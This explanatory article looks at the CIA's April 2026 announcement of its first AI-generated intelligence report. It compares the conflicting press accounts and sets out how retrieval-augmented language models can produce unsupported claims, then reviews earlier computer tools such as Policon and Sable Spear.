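# The CIA's AI-written intelligence report, announced in April 2026, compared with earlier AI use by intelligence agencies

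## How an intelligence report is made and where a machine can take part

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the United States' foreign intelligence service. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that it had used artificial intelligence (AI) to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's news item *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) made a stronger claim in its title. Judging either claim requires knowing what counts as an intelligence report and which parts of making one a machine can do.

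The CIA says it collects foreign intelligence, produces analysis and, when the president directs it, conducts covert action. It does not make or recommend policy. MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service, is its nearest British counterpart but has a narrower job. According to MI6's *About us*, its mission is to collect foreign intelligence, and the Foreign Secretary is responsible for its work. Other British offices write most of the broad assessments for ministers.

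*AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes how decision-makers delegate "their senses and sense-making" to intelligence services. A minister cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so an officer recruits somebody who can. Someone then has to work out what the recruit's information means.

### Raw reports and finished intelligence

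Martin's two halves lead to two kinds of document, both of which agencies call reports. A raw intelligence report passes on what one source or collection system provided, with little or no interpretation. Finished intelligence weighs several sources and gives policymakers a judgement. In the primer on the FBI's *Intelligence Branch* page, raw intelligence is "the dots", pieces of information that go out one at a time, and finished reports "connect the dots". *What We Do*, an older CIA page, gives the example of imagery analysts, who report what they see in satellite pictures, such as the number of airplanes at a foreign base. Other analysts then combine the relevant information from every available source and assess what is happening, why, what may come next and what it means for the United States.

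The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* quotes a Cabinet Office document that requires even raw, single-source intelligence to be evaluated for reliability before it circulates. According to the same document, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, circulate "mainly single source intelligence". The Joint Intelligence Organisation produces all-source assessments for the prime minister, which a committee of senior officials usually reviews and endorses.

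"A machine wrote an intelligence report" can describe very different tasks. The software might produce a paragraph counting the ships in a satellite picture, or it might use an agent's message to produce a report for a minister that rejects a foreign government's public explanation and states what that government is really doing. An analyst may catch a wrong ship count by comparing it with other reports, but a wrong conclusion in a finished report goes to the person who will act on it, often with no later analyst to make that comparison.

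### Six stages and one closed port

Producing an intelligence report involves six stages: choosing the question, selecting sources, extracting information, forming the judgement, drafting the text, and reviewing and releasing it. In practice, the work moves back and forth between these stages. A hypothetical example shows who does what.

Suppose a country's main cargo port stops working. A satellite image taken on Tuesday shows empty berths and eleven ships at anchor outside the breakwater. A local newspaper prints the port authority's announcement of a ten-day closure for dredging. An agent who works as a clerk in the harbour master's office reports that the navy ordered the closure and that army trucks have been arriving at night.

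*Choosing the question.* In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence sets formal requirements, following guidance from the president and senior advisers, and managers turn these into assignments. A trade official would ask when ships can dock again, while a defence official would ask whether the country is moving weapons. The manager in this case picks the weapons question. Her choice settles much of what the report will contain, since the same evidence could have been used for a report on freight delays.

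*Selecting sources.* The analyst looks through incoming material and asks collectors for more, perhaps a second satellite pass or a question for the clerk. Machines are good candidates for the sifting. But in *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a study by the US policy organisation SCSP and an Australian partner, intelligence practitioners warned against filtering out everything except the most relevant items, because analysts build their expertise by reading around the subject. Such a filter could discard last autumn's tender for a dredging contract as clutter, although the tender bears directly on whether the dredging story is true.

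*Extracting information.* An imagery analyst counts the ships, a translator translates the newspaper item, and the case officer who handles the clerk writes up his message without revealing his identity. The officer also has to ask how the clerk knows what he reports. The CIA's *Collectors Role in Evaluation* warns that a collector who relies on a source's established rating "is flirting with disaster", because a source's access and motives change, and so does his competence when the subject is new. This clerk sees the berth schedule every day, but may know about the army trucks only from gossip at the gate. This step produces three raw reports, each of which could go out to readers on its own.

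*Forming the judgement.* An all-source analyst weighs the three sources. The image fits either explanation, although it shows no dredger. The newspaper item shows what the port authority announced, but not its reasons. Only the clerk points to the navy. The analyst concludes, with moderate confidence, that the government has probably closed the port to move military cargo. Her confidence is no higher because the conclusion depends heavily on one person. US analytic standards, chiefly Intelligence Community Directive 203, require her to state that uncertainty.

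*Drafting the text.* The analyst writes a page with one central argument and a few strong pieces of evidence, which is how SCSP's study describes a typical analytic product.

*Reviewing and releasing.* In a step called coordination, naval and economic specialists check the draft against their own teams' views. Supervisors, managers and professional editors then review it, and executives also review reports meant for some readers. The finished report represents the agency's view rather than the analyst's own. The last step is dissemination, which means sending the report to readers outside the office that made it.

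### How a language model writes from supplied documents

Software could do some of the work at any of these stages, but most of the public argument concerns generative AI, especially large language models, which developers train on huge quantities of text to continue and compose text. A model's training data cannot include intelligence collected after training, such as a new satellite image, so developers often connect the model to a search system that can supply newer material. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

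*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from 415 public reports on conflict, sanctions and similar subjects, using the usual steps. Software cut the reports into about 55,000 passages, half of them shorter than 725 characters. For each question, it ranked the passages by closeness of meaning and, separately, by shared words, then merged the two rankings and kept the top eight. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contained those eight passages, the question and some rules. The model had to answer only from the passages, cite them as it went, hedge its inferences, and state when the evidence was insufficient.

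The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) sets the process out as a product of probabilities, which written at length is:

P(A | Q) = P(C | Q) × P(a₁ | Q, C) × P(a₂ | a₁, Q, C) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, Q, C)

Here Q is the question, C is the retrieved passages, and A is the answer, made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ. The first factor represents the search. Each later factor is the probability of the next token given the question, the passages and the tokens already written. The passages make some continuations much more likely than others, but no factor measures whether the completed sentence agrees with them, so a developer who wants that check has to add it. Where the model writes its own citations, as in the system that Solopova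 and colleagues built, it generates them token by token like the rest of the answer.

This leaves several points at which the model can hallucinate, meaning present a false statement as fact. One is the search. Suppose the clerk's message mentions "berths" and "the navy's order" but not "closure", so it ranks ninth in a large archive and is not passed to the model. The model then has no evidence about the navy. It should report only the announced dredging or flag the evidence as insufficient, but it may instead fill the gap from its training data, for example with a strike that shut the same port years ago.

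*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls this parametric leakage and measures it in three commercial products. The researchers loaded 1,000 documents into each product and included 18 questions that the documents could not answer, asking each question three times. One product answered anyway in 17% of the trials, another in 22% and the third in 98%. Yet across the whole question set, all three were right at least 97% of the time when they answered. An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem because some answers that should have been withheld happen to be true, as were 33 of the 53 from the product with the 98% rate. Eighteen questions is a small sample, and the researchers work for the company whose product did best on them. But the gap between 17% and 98% is too wide to be chance, and the other two products had explicit instructions to decline.

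The answer can also be wrong even when retrieval succeeds. *SoK* (2026), a review of such systems, attributes these errors to passages that are on the right topic but lack the needed fact, documents that contradict one another, and models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. Contradictory documents are normal in intelligence work, and the port file contains them from the start. The review adds that in systems that repeatedly search and write, an early false claim can become the input for later rounds.

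Smaller errors are harder to see. The model might write that the navy closed the port on Monday, when the clerk named the navy but not the day. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a real case, in which a claim joined an unsupported date to a supported fact. A citation after such a sentence would point to a real document that supports only half of it. The citation itself may also be false, as when the model cites the imagery report for trucks that appear in no image. In tests reported in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), models invented all or part of some citations, and the experts reading the answers seldom noticed until the researchers gave them a list of errors to look for. One expert had noticed the problem earlier, but only because the model got that expert's own name wrong.

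Models seem to do less well at the judgement stage. Solopova and colleagues found that models had most trouble with questions about inference and risk, even when given the right passages, and those are the questions that finished intelligence exists to answer. The strongest current systems may well do better, because Solopova and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Do Rosario and colleagues ran their products with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Still, the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) finds the same divide in other work. It cites one system with 96% citation accuracy, but also an evaluation in which no model wrote an acceptable report on the harder problem of who was behind a cyberattack. Text that looks like an intelligence report is now easy to produce, so its format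 is poor evidence that anyone has verified it.

### Four meanings of "no human involvement"

In the port example, if the agency announced that it had produced a report on the closure with "no human involvement", that description would fit at least four different events.

The model may have done all the drafting. In the example, the analyst weighs the three raw reports, concludes that the closure is probably military, and gives the model her conclusion and evidence. The model writes the page and her supervisor edits it. The model has then done one of the six stages, and arguably not the most important one.

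A report written by a person may contain no human judgement. This time the analyst loads the three reports and asks the model why the port has closed. It answers that the navy is probably moving military cargo and gives its level of confidence. She rewrites every sentence because she dislikes the prose, but keeps the conclusion. The judgement that policymakers wanted from the report therefore came from the model, even though she wrote the text.

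Releasing a report without human review is a separate matter, and it is easiest to imagine with raw reports. Software could count the ships in each new image and send "eleven at anchor" straight to subscribers. If three of the eleven are fishing boats, nobody can catch the error before readers have the report. Human review calls for some caution too. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. A reviewer who approves a smooth page without opening the clerk's message has checked little more than the writing.

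Finally, software may have carried out every stage on its own. It would have monitored a list of ports, detected the empty berths, framed a question, retrieved the newspaper item and the clerk's message, reached a conclusion, written the report and sent it out. People would still have built the software, decided which ports and archives it would cover, and given it the standing task of reporting closures. The report would also have relied on the clerk and on the officer who judged him worth listening to.

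Choices of that kind can matter more than any later edit. When Solopova and colleagues assembled their collection, AI agents browsed for and downloaded the documents, following one set of written instructions about which kinds of publisher to include. The instructions limited them to English-language material and excluded anything behind a paywall. People then opened about a third of the documents to check them. In the port example, the same language rule would exclude the local newspaper and its dredging announcement, the only evidence for an innocent explanation. Every report the system wrote about the closure would then lean towards a naval explanation, even if no one edited the text.

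The usual labels for these cases overlap. In an AI-assisted report, a machine did part of the work and a person wrote or approved the result. In a machine-generated report, a machine produced the content, whether or not anybody reviewed it before release. A page that a model writes and a supervisor approves is therefore both. A reader normally cannot tell from the page whether a person or a machine did the thinking. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed "do not travel with the document". Two port reports could match word for word even if an analyst had spent a week weighing doubts about the clerk for one and a machine had produced the other in a few seconds. Only the agency's own records would show which was which.

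## The CIA report announced in April 2026

Ellis announced the report on 9 April 2026, in a speech at a Washington summit on AI and intelligence. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit organisation that works on technology and national security, hosted the summit. SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence* reports an audience of more than 700. Ellis also talked about competition with China, cyber operations and the CIA's plans for buying and using AI, and most accounts of the speech mention the report in a single sentence. The CIA has not released the report.

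All the published accounts paraphrase Ellis's remark about the report without quoting it, and they differ on how much of the work the AI did.

### The competing accounts

According to Politico, the agency "recently used AI to create its first-ever autonomous intelligence report". OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, a trade-press brief, reprints Politico's opening, including that sentence. In Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis says that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The host's write-up, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls it the "first-ever AI-assisted intelligence report". Eight days after the speech, Semafor described a report "written without human involvement".

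Ellis may not have called the report "autonomous" himself. Politico quotes him directly several times in the same article but leaves this word outside quotation marks. Defense One quotes him using the word that day in a forecast that within a decade the CIA will treat AI tools as an "autonomous mission partner". He may have used it for the report too, or Politico may have borrowed it from the forecast. SCSP's event page has no transcript, so anyone who wants his exact words has to look for them in the summit videos on YouTube, to which SCSP directs readers.

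Even if he did use the word "autonomous", readers can conclude little from it, because nobody has published a definition of an autonomous intelligence report. The term could describe a program that counts ships and sends out the totals unsupervised, or a model that writes a page on the closed port from reports chosen by an analyst, who can still discard the page.

Defense One uses the verb "generate", which supports calling this a machine-generated report but doesn't indicate who posed the question or who read the text afterwards. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, a longer version of the same article, adds that humans "would still be looped into the process", but this refers to the assistants the CIA plans to introduce, not to the report.

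SCSP's wording, "AI-assisted", is the most modest, but this can hardly have been the first report to fit that description literally. Ellis said the CIA tested 300 AI projects in 2025, some of them for translation and for processing large datasets, and both the CIA and MI6 had said in 2024 that they used generative AI. Any analyst who had relied on a machine translation had already written an AI-assisted report. If this report was a first of any kind, the software must have done something more, most likely writing the text. Read that way, SCSP's account agrees with Defense One's.

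Semafor made the strongest claim about the report with the least evidence. Politico had described it as the CIA's own first autonomous report ("its first-ever"). Semafor called it "the first intelligence report", implying that no other agency had produced one, and replaced "autonomous" with "without human involvement". The item repeats a remark about AI co-workers that Politico had also quoted and gives no further evidence about the report, so it is probably a rewording of Politico's story rather than independent confirmation. Further down, Semafor says only that the report "may be the first" of its kind. Even that is doubtful, because another US agency had said in 2025 that it was releasing satellite intelligence that no human hands had touched. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* also strengthened the claim, crediting Politico with the news of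 a "fully autonomous" report, though Politico had not written "fully".

The accounts closest to the speech therefore support only the claim that software produced the content of a CIA intelligence report at some point before 9 April 2026, and that the agency counted this as a first. The word "autonomous" could imply that people had no part in it, but only Semafor says so outright.

According to Politico, Ellis said that AI could play a larger part in crafting intelligence in future, but that the agency would ensure "human beings are the ones making key decisions". This promise is about future practice, so it does not show whether anyone approved this report. It is also unclear which decisions count as key. In the port example, they might include the manager's choice to ask about weapons rather than freight, or Ellis may have meant only what policymakers do after reading the report.

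### What the CIA has not disclosed

To work out which of the six stages the machine carried out, an outsider would need to know at least the following, and the CIA has published none of it:

- The subject, which could be anything from a count of vessels to a forecast of a foreign leader's next move.
- The date. Politico has "recently". Defense One mentions the report in the same sentence as the projects of 2025, and SCSP counts it among those projects, so it could date from 2025 or from the first months of 2026.
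- The model, and the company that supplied it.
- The sources. The software may have read secret messages from agents, or nothing but newspapers.
- The length and the classification level.
- The readers, if there were any outside the office that made it.
- The human review. Somebody may have checked every claim against its source, or only corrected the prose, or done neither.
- The number of attempts. If officers ran the software fifty times and kept the best page, their selection was itself a form of human judgement.
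- The type of report, raw or finished.

At the same summit, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued for keeping a human in the loop. According to SCSP's summary, he said analysts should be free to experiment broadly without exposing policymakers to unrefined outputs. If the CIA works that way, its first machine-generated report could have been a trial that no policymaker saw. Every version of Ellis's remark is as consistent with a trial as with a released product.

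The only clue to the type of report comes from a technologist who heard the speech and wrote on Legal Tech Monitor that the report was "a milestone for the Directorate of Operations", the part of the CIA that recruits and runs agents. Officers there mostly write up what individual sources have told them, so a report from that directorate would probably be raw intelligence. The software might, for instance, have put a case officer's meeting notes into the agency's standard format. That would save time, but it is a much smaller task than weighing an agent's account against satellite images and newspaper reports.

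The lead is weak, because no other account mentions the directorate and the post is unreliable on details. It says the CIA's reporting on foreign technology grew by 200%, although its own text says this reporting doubled, which is growth of 100%. It also says automated agents already sift data for analysts, a task that Defense One lists among the future uses. Politico's article suggests a finished product instead, because it is about the CIA's analytic work, the writing of assessments for policymakers, and presents the report as an early result of bringing AI into that work. The word "report" doesn't settle the question, since it covers both kinds. The question remains open unless the recording confirms the blog's account.

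### AI co-workers and teams of agents

Ellis was more forthcoming about the CIA's plans, and here reporters quoted him directly.

The figure of 300 projects does not show how much of the CIA's daily work involves AI. Nobody has published a list, and a project might be a translation tool that hundreds of officers use every day or an abandoned trial. The sources also describe the projects differently. Politico says the CIA was testing 300 in 2025, Defense One says it had more than 300, and SCSP says the agency is managing them.

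Ellis said the agency would have AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms, the software analysts use, within the next couple of years. He described "a kind of classified version of generative AI" that would help with basic tasks. It would sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to review. It would also help them draft key judgements, test their conclusions, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the rules for sound analysis.

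Defense One quotes Ellis as saying, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts." That is hard to guarantee when the co-worker helps with key judgements, which are the main conclusions of a finished assessment and may be all that a busy reader reads. Suppose the co-worker offers the port analyst a first draft: "The navy has probably closed the port to move weapons." She now has to accept or reject a conclusion instead of reaching her own. The word "weapons" also goes beyond her evidence, which supports only military cargo. If she reaches her own conclusion first and then asks for help with the wording, Ellis's description is accurate. The published accounts do not cover whether analysts reach their conclusions before the co-worker offers a draft.

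People disagree about what the standards require, which complicates comparing drafts with them, even though this use looks safer because the software would be checking a person's work. For example, in a press release of 20 February, seven weeks before the speech, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantively revised. The CIA said they fell short of analytic tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds of finished reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed with the board.

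The CIA had originally issued all 19 documents, presumably after its usual rounds of review, so two sets of reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the same documents. A program can easily check that a draft gives a level of confidence or names its sources. If the CIA also uses it to check for political slant, the result will depend on whose idea of slant went into the instructions, and an analyst may find that result harder to dispute than a colleague's judgment.

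Ellis also forecast that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The aim is to increase the speed and scale of intelligence work. According to SCSP's summary, the change would free officers from routine sifting and leave them more time for critical thinking, mentoring and high-stakes judgement. Review would also change, because officers would no longer know the evidence behind a page from having written it. An officer responsible for the output of ten agents would have to read the sources for each page or accept it unchecked.

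The CIA expected AI to help with basic tasks in two years and to work as an autonomous partner in ten, so in April 2026 it was probably not routinely letting software run all six stages. The report could still have been a single demonstration on a convenient subject.

### Suppliers and the Anthropic dispute

Private companies build the most capable models, and Ellis did not want the CIA to depend on any one of them. According to Defense One, he warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit what the agency does with AI, and the agency wants to buy from several suppliers. Legal Tech Monitor reports that he also said it would be a trap to think any one company had a significant advantage over the others. According to Politico, he said private companies would not dictate how and when the CIA lawfully used their technology.

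He named no company, but Politico interpreted his comments as criticism of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering all federal agencies to phase out its products. In August, a California judge found the Pentagon's designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. Anthropic was considering a further challenge, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

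The September ruling concerns Defense Department work, but the phase-out order was addressed to every federal agency, including the CIA. If the system behind the April report used Claude, the order would have required the CIA to replace the model and presumably to test the replacement from the beginning. In a comparison by do Rosario and colleagues, three commercial products differed widely in how often they answered without evidence, so a good result with one company's product is weak evidence of how another's will behave. Using several suppliers protects the CIA from losing its tools overnight, but it requires repeating that testing for each supplier.

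### From April to December 2026

Ratcliffe spoke on 30 June at a conference held by Amazon's cloud-computing business, in what the Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026) calls his first major public speech as director. In the prepared text, which the CIA later published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he said he wanted to focus on what the agency had collectively done and how it was adapting to new technology. He listed operations in Venezuela and Iran, a reorganisation and a new way of buying software, but did not mention a report written by AI.

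Most of what he said about technology was about speed. Acquiring a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, and by then the product was out of date. The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and Ratcliffe said it had made nearly 400 in half a year. With AI, the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that a risk-free approach to emerging technology "doesn't exist".

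This rule is reasonable for buying software, since the agency can stop using a tool that works poorly. It suits intelligence reports less well, because a policymaker may act on a finished assessment the same day, and a correction a week later will not undo the action. Ratcliffe did not discuss machine-written reports, so it is unclear whether he would take the same risks with them. He did say that good intelligence requires good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow". His statement is as general as the similar assurance Ellis gave in April.

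The headline of AFP's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026) comes from Ratcliffe's remark that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". His comments on the agency's data are more relevant to report-writing. He said the CIA was making an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise its data and connect its separate holdings. If a clerk's message about a port is in one database and a satellite image of the port is in another that the software cannot reach, the model will write about the port without the image. The agency still had this work to do in June, which suggests that any report its software wrote before April drew on a limited set of files.

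The director's silence about the April report proves little. He was speaking to suppliers, and the report may be secret or may have been a small experiment. Still, he had an obvious opportunity to mention it, since he was listing his agency's achievements in technology to an audience that would have enjoyed the story.

Ellis spoke again on 8 September at a cybersecurity conference in Washington. According to MeriTalk, he said that the CIA was already giving officers advanced AI models and expected to find more uses as it paired them with real-world data. That is sooner than the couple of years he had allowed in April, but giving officers access to a model is a smaller job than building one into every analytic platform. He also said he wants the workforce in five years to be "elite", "minimal" and more technical than today's. If the CIA becomes smaller while its software writes more, each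 officer will have more machine-written text to check. MeriTalk's account does not mention the April report.

In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the agency, argues that generative AI calls for rethinking the whole craft of intelligence, including analysis. He warns that without this rethinking, the US intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice. He argues for investment and new policy, with much more urgency than Ellis's ten-year timetable suggests.

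On 5 December Ratcliffe gave a long interview at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. Asharq Al-Awsat's *CIA Chief Says Russia Won't End Ukraine War this Winter* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, highlights his remarks on the war in Ukraine, Iran's nuclear programme and a warning he had given Cuba's leaders. Eight months after Ellis's speech, no official appears to have said publicly what the AI-written report was about.

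## Computer forecasts and data searches before chatbots

Computers had helped to form American intelligence judgements long before the April report. In the 1980s the CIA used a computer model to forecast how foreign political disputes would end. Around 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, hired a company whose software searched the internet for fentanyl traffickers. Both projects used computers to help with the thinking, which Ellis said AI would leave to analysts.

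### Early computing at the CIA

In 1964 the CIA was already worried about Soviet advances in "artificial-intelligence", as it then spelled the term, Mulligan recounts in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). Soviet researchers were using supervised machine learning to quickly assess how serious burns were. In supervised learning, people give a program labeled examples, such as burns graded by doctors, and the program learns which features go with each label. Developers still train much image-recognition software this way.

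CIA officers have noticed the parallel with the present. Kenneth Malphurs, who belongs to the CIA's Senior Analytic Service, called his article on AI in the June 2026 issue of the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence* (Vol. 70, No. 2), "We Have Been Here Before".

By the 1970s CIA analysts were applying statistics to political questions. They estimated the chance of war in the Middle East with Bayesian analysis, which revises a probability as each new piece of evidence arrives, and used regression to measure how the economy affected votes for the left in France. The CIA had its own staff do this work, on a small scale, while the State and Defense Departments mostly left it to outside researchers.

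### Policon and the arithmetic of power

Stanley Feder spent twenty years as a political analyst and National Intelligence Officer at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. His article "Factions and Policon" described new computer tools for analysing politics. He wrote it for the CIA's internal journal, and a 1995 collection reprinted it. Policon's designer, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, has published how it works.

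An analyst began with a question whose possible answers lie along a line, such as how fully France would take part in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. The analyst then supplied three numbers for every person or group with a stake in the answer, which Bueno de Mesquita defines in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011). Position is what the actor currently demands, which may differ from its ideal outcome. Influence is how far it could sway the others if everyone tried their hardest. Salience is the priority it gives the issue.

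Take the closed port again, and suppose the question is how long the government will keep it shut. An analyst might enter these figures:

| Actor | Position (days closed) | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade ministry | 10 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| President's office | 30 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Navy | 90 | 80 | 50% | 40 |

Each actor's weight is its influence multiplied by salience, so a powerful president who is busy with other things counts for less than a ministry focused on the issue. The weights total 100. Adding them in order from the shortest closure gives 40 for the ministry and 60 with the president's office included, which is more than half. The president's 30 days is therefore the weighted median, the position that would beat any other in a vote if each actor voted with its full weight. The weighted average is 46 days.

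If the analyst learns that the navy cares more than she thought and raises its salience to 90%, its weight becomes 72 and the total 132. The other two actors together still have only 60, less than the 66 they need, so the median triples to 90 days, while the average rises only to about 57. Feder considered this sensitivity an advantage because it gave analysts "a list of political factors to monitor", but it also means that a careless guess about one actor can decide the result.

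The median was only the starting point. Policon also calculated which actors would put pressure on which others. For an actor A thinking of challenging an actor B, the expected value of the challenge is:

EU(challenge) = (1 − S_B) × U(win) + S_B × [P_A × U(win) + (1 − P_A) × U(lose)]

S_B is B's salience, which the model treats as the probability that B resists. P_A is A's chance of winning if B resists, allowing for the support each side expects from others, and U is the value of an outcome to A. For simplicity, a win is worth 1 here and a loss 0. Using the figures in the table, S_B is 0.2 if the navy challenges the president's office. The trade ministry sides with the president because his position is closer to its own, which leaves the navy with 40 of the 100 units of weight and makes P_A 0.4. The challenge is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.88, to the navy, mostly because the president pays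 little attention to the issue and will probably give way without a fight.

The model compared that value with the value of leaving the other side alone. It made four such estimates for each pair of actors, or twelve for three actors, because each side also had to guess how the other saw the contest. As actors made concessions, the median changed, and the forecast changed with it.

People still chose the question, rated every actor and wrote the report. The software only combined their estimates into a conclusion, but policymakers want finished intelligence for its conclusion.

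### How accurate was Policon?

Feder reported that the model was right about 90% of the time, and Bueno de Mesquita says his evaluations covered more than 1,700 cases. The analysts who supplied the model's numbers were also right about 90% of the time, but Feder argued that the model was more precise. He distinguished between forecasts that hit the target, meaning they pointed in the right direction, and more precise forecasts that hit the bull's eye. Policon hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts. Feder also found that when the model and the analysts disagreed, the model proved right, even though all its information came from them.

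It is unclear how close a forecast had to be to count as a bull's eye. If the port reopened after 36 days, someone would have to decide whether a forecast of 30 days counted. Bueno de Mesquita, who has an interest in the result, concedes that most of the published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy. The model may also have scored better because its forecasts were more specific. In *The New Nostradamus*, a profile of Bueno de Mesquita, Feder says that the CIA's analyses, even when right, "were vague compared to the model's forecasts". An analyst who writes that the port will stay closed "for some weeks" can hardly hit a bull's eye, even if she privately expects an exact number of days.

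Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing experts' political predictions, raised a different doubt, that a forecaster can be right 90% of the time by answering easy questions, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita replied in *Judging Judgment* (2010) with a list of questions on which people had used his models, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. Few people would call those questions easy, but the list mixes Feder's examples with other researchers' and does not show how hard the typical question was.

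Tetlock also suspected that the model did no more than averaging does, and some evidence supports him. When researchers tested several models on European Union decisions, Christopher Achen found that an average of the members' positions, weighted by influence and salience, did at least as well as any of the complex models. Bueno de Mesquita replies that his model suits disputes in which one party can threaten another, which is rare in EU bargaining. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how much the model's calculations about challenges added to the CIA's forecasts. Much of the benefit may have come from making analysts write down who wanted what and how badly. Feder said that the way analysts provided the data helped them avoid traps such as expecting the future to look like the past.

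Outsiders cannot settle the matter by rerunning the CIA's forecasts. McKelvey's freedom-of-information request, *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, asked the agency for the software, manuals and studies of both Policon and FACTIONS. The request's page lists it as awaiting a response, with an estimated completion date of October 2023.

Feder blamed the limited appeal of such methods on "an organizational culture that sees an 'analyst' as someone who writes reports". People who used models were "methodologists", a separate group that presumably had lower status. Policon could reach a conclusion but could not write it up. The software behind the April 2026 report could evidently write, but nobody outside the agency knows whether it also reached the report's conclusions.

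### Sable Spear and the fentanyl networks

Traffickers can make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, almost anywhere, so the fentanyl trade is harder to measure than the trade in cocaine, whose raw material grows in only a few places. Brian Drake, who led a DIA team studying the problem, proposed a project he called Sable Spear, which would use AI to map the whole illicit network as close to real time as possible. His colleague Craig Dudley described it in the CIA's journal as an experiment in applying AI to the entire intelligence process (*Lessons from SABLE SPEAR*, 2021).

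DIA asked a Silicon Valley start-up to find the networks distributing illicit fentanyl. DIA analysts suggested some useful data and described a few patterns they knew, but the company did the rest of the research itself, using only publicly available information. It had to show its evidence to the standard required for finished intelligence. The analysts expected to have trouble with AI terminology, so they borrowed two data scientists from another agency to explain it.

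The software drew on 43 million websites, eight million cargo receipts, a billion satellite images and about 20 other sources, according to Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019). It looked for mismatches between them. If a satellite image showed an empty field at a company's registered address, Drake took that as a strong sign of deception. Website code was another clue, because developers reuse their work. Five apparently separate shops built with the same unusual combination of tools probably belonged to one network.

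In a later phase, the team scored each suspect on a "criminality index". Someone who had posted 30 advertisements for fentanyl scored higher than someone who had posted four, and also selling cocaine and forged documents raised the score further. Until the evidence showed otherwise, the company had to treat everyone it came across as an American and could not reveal them to intelligence customers.

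The company presented its first results after four months. Dudley reports that it had identified twice as many companies engaged in illicit activity, five times as many people and ten times as many illicit activities as DIA's own analysts had.

Other officials used the same percentages for different comparisons. Drake told a conference in August 2019 that they were increases since his team had hired contractors to scale up the project, which had by then been running for most of a year. The baseline could therefore have been an earlier version of Sable Spear rather than unaided analysts. DIA's press release, Van Dam's *Defense Intelligence Agency uses artificial intelligence to confront opioid crisis* (2019), describes the 900% as growth since the project began.

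None of these accounts gives the counts behind the percentages, or the share of the software's finds that were wrong. Dudley says only that analysts judged some of them to be false positives and that the company corrected its algorithms. To see why the share of errors matters, suppose the analysts had correctly listed 100 traffickers and the software had listed 500 people, 200 of them by mistake. The software would have found three times as many traffickers, but it would also have flagged 200 innocent people to the police. The 900% figure is even harder to interpret because it may count each advertisement separately, as the criminality index did, in which case a few busy sellers could account for much of the increase.

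A program that reads 43 million websites will find more targets than a small team, and these figures compare only the number found. They do not show that the program was better at deciding which targets mattered. The project was plainly useful for finding leads, and US officials valued the results enough to share them with the Chinese authorities while urging a crackdown. But Drake said his team was producing more targets than anyone could act on, so finding more would not have helped much unless somebody could also pick out the right ones.

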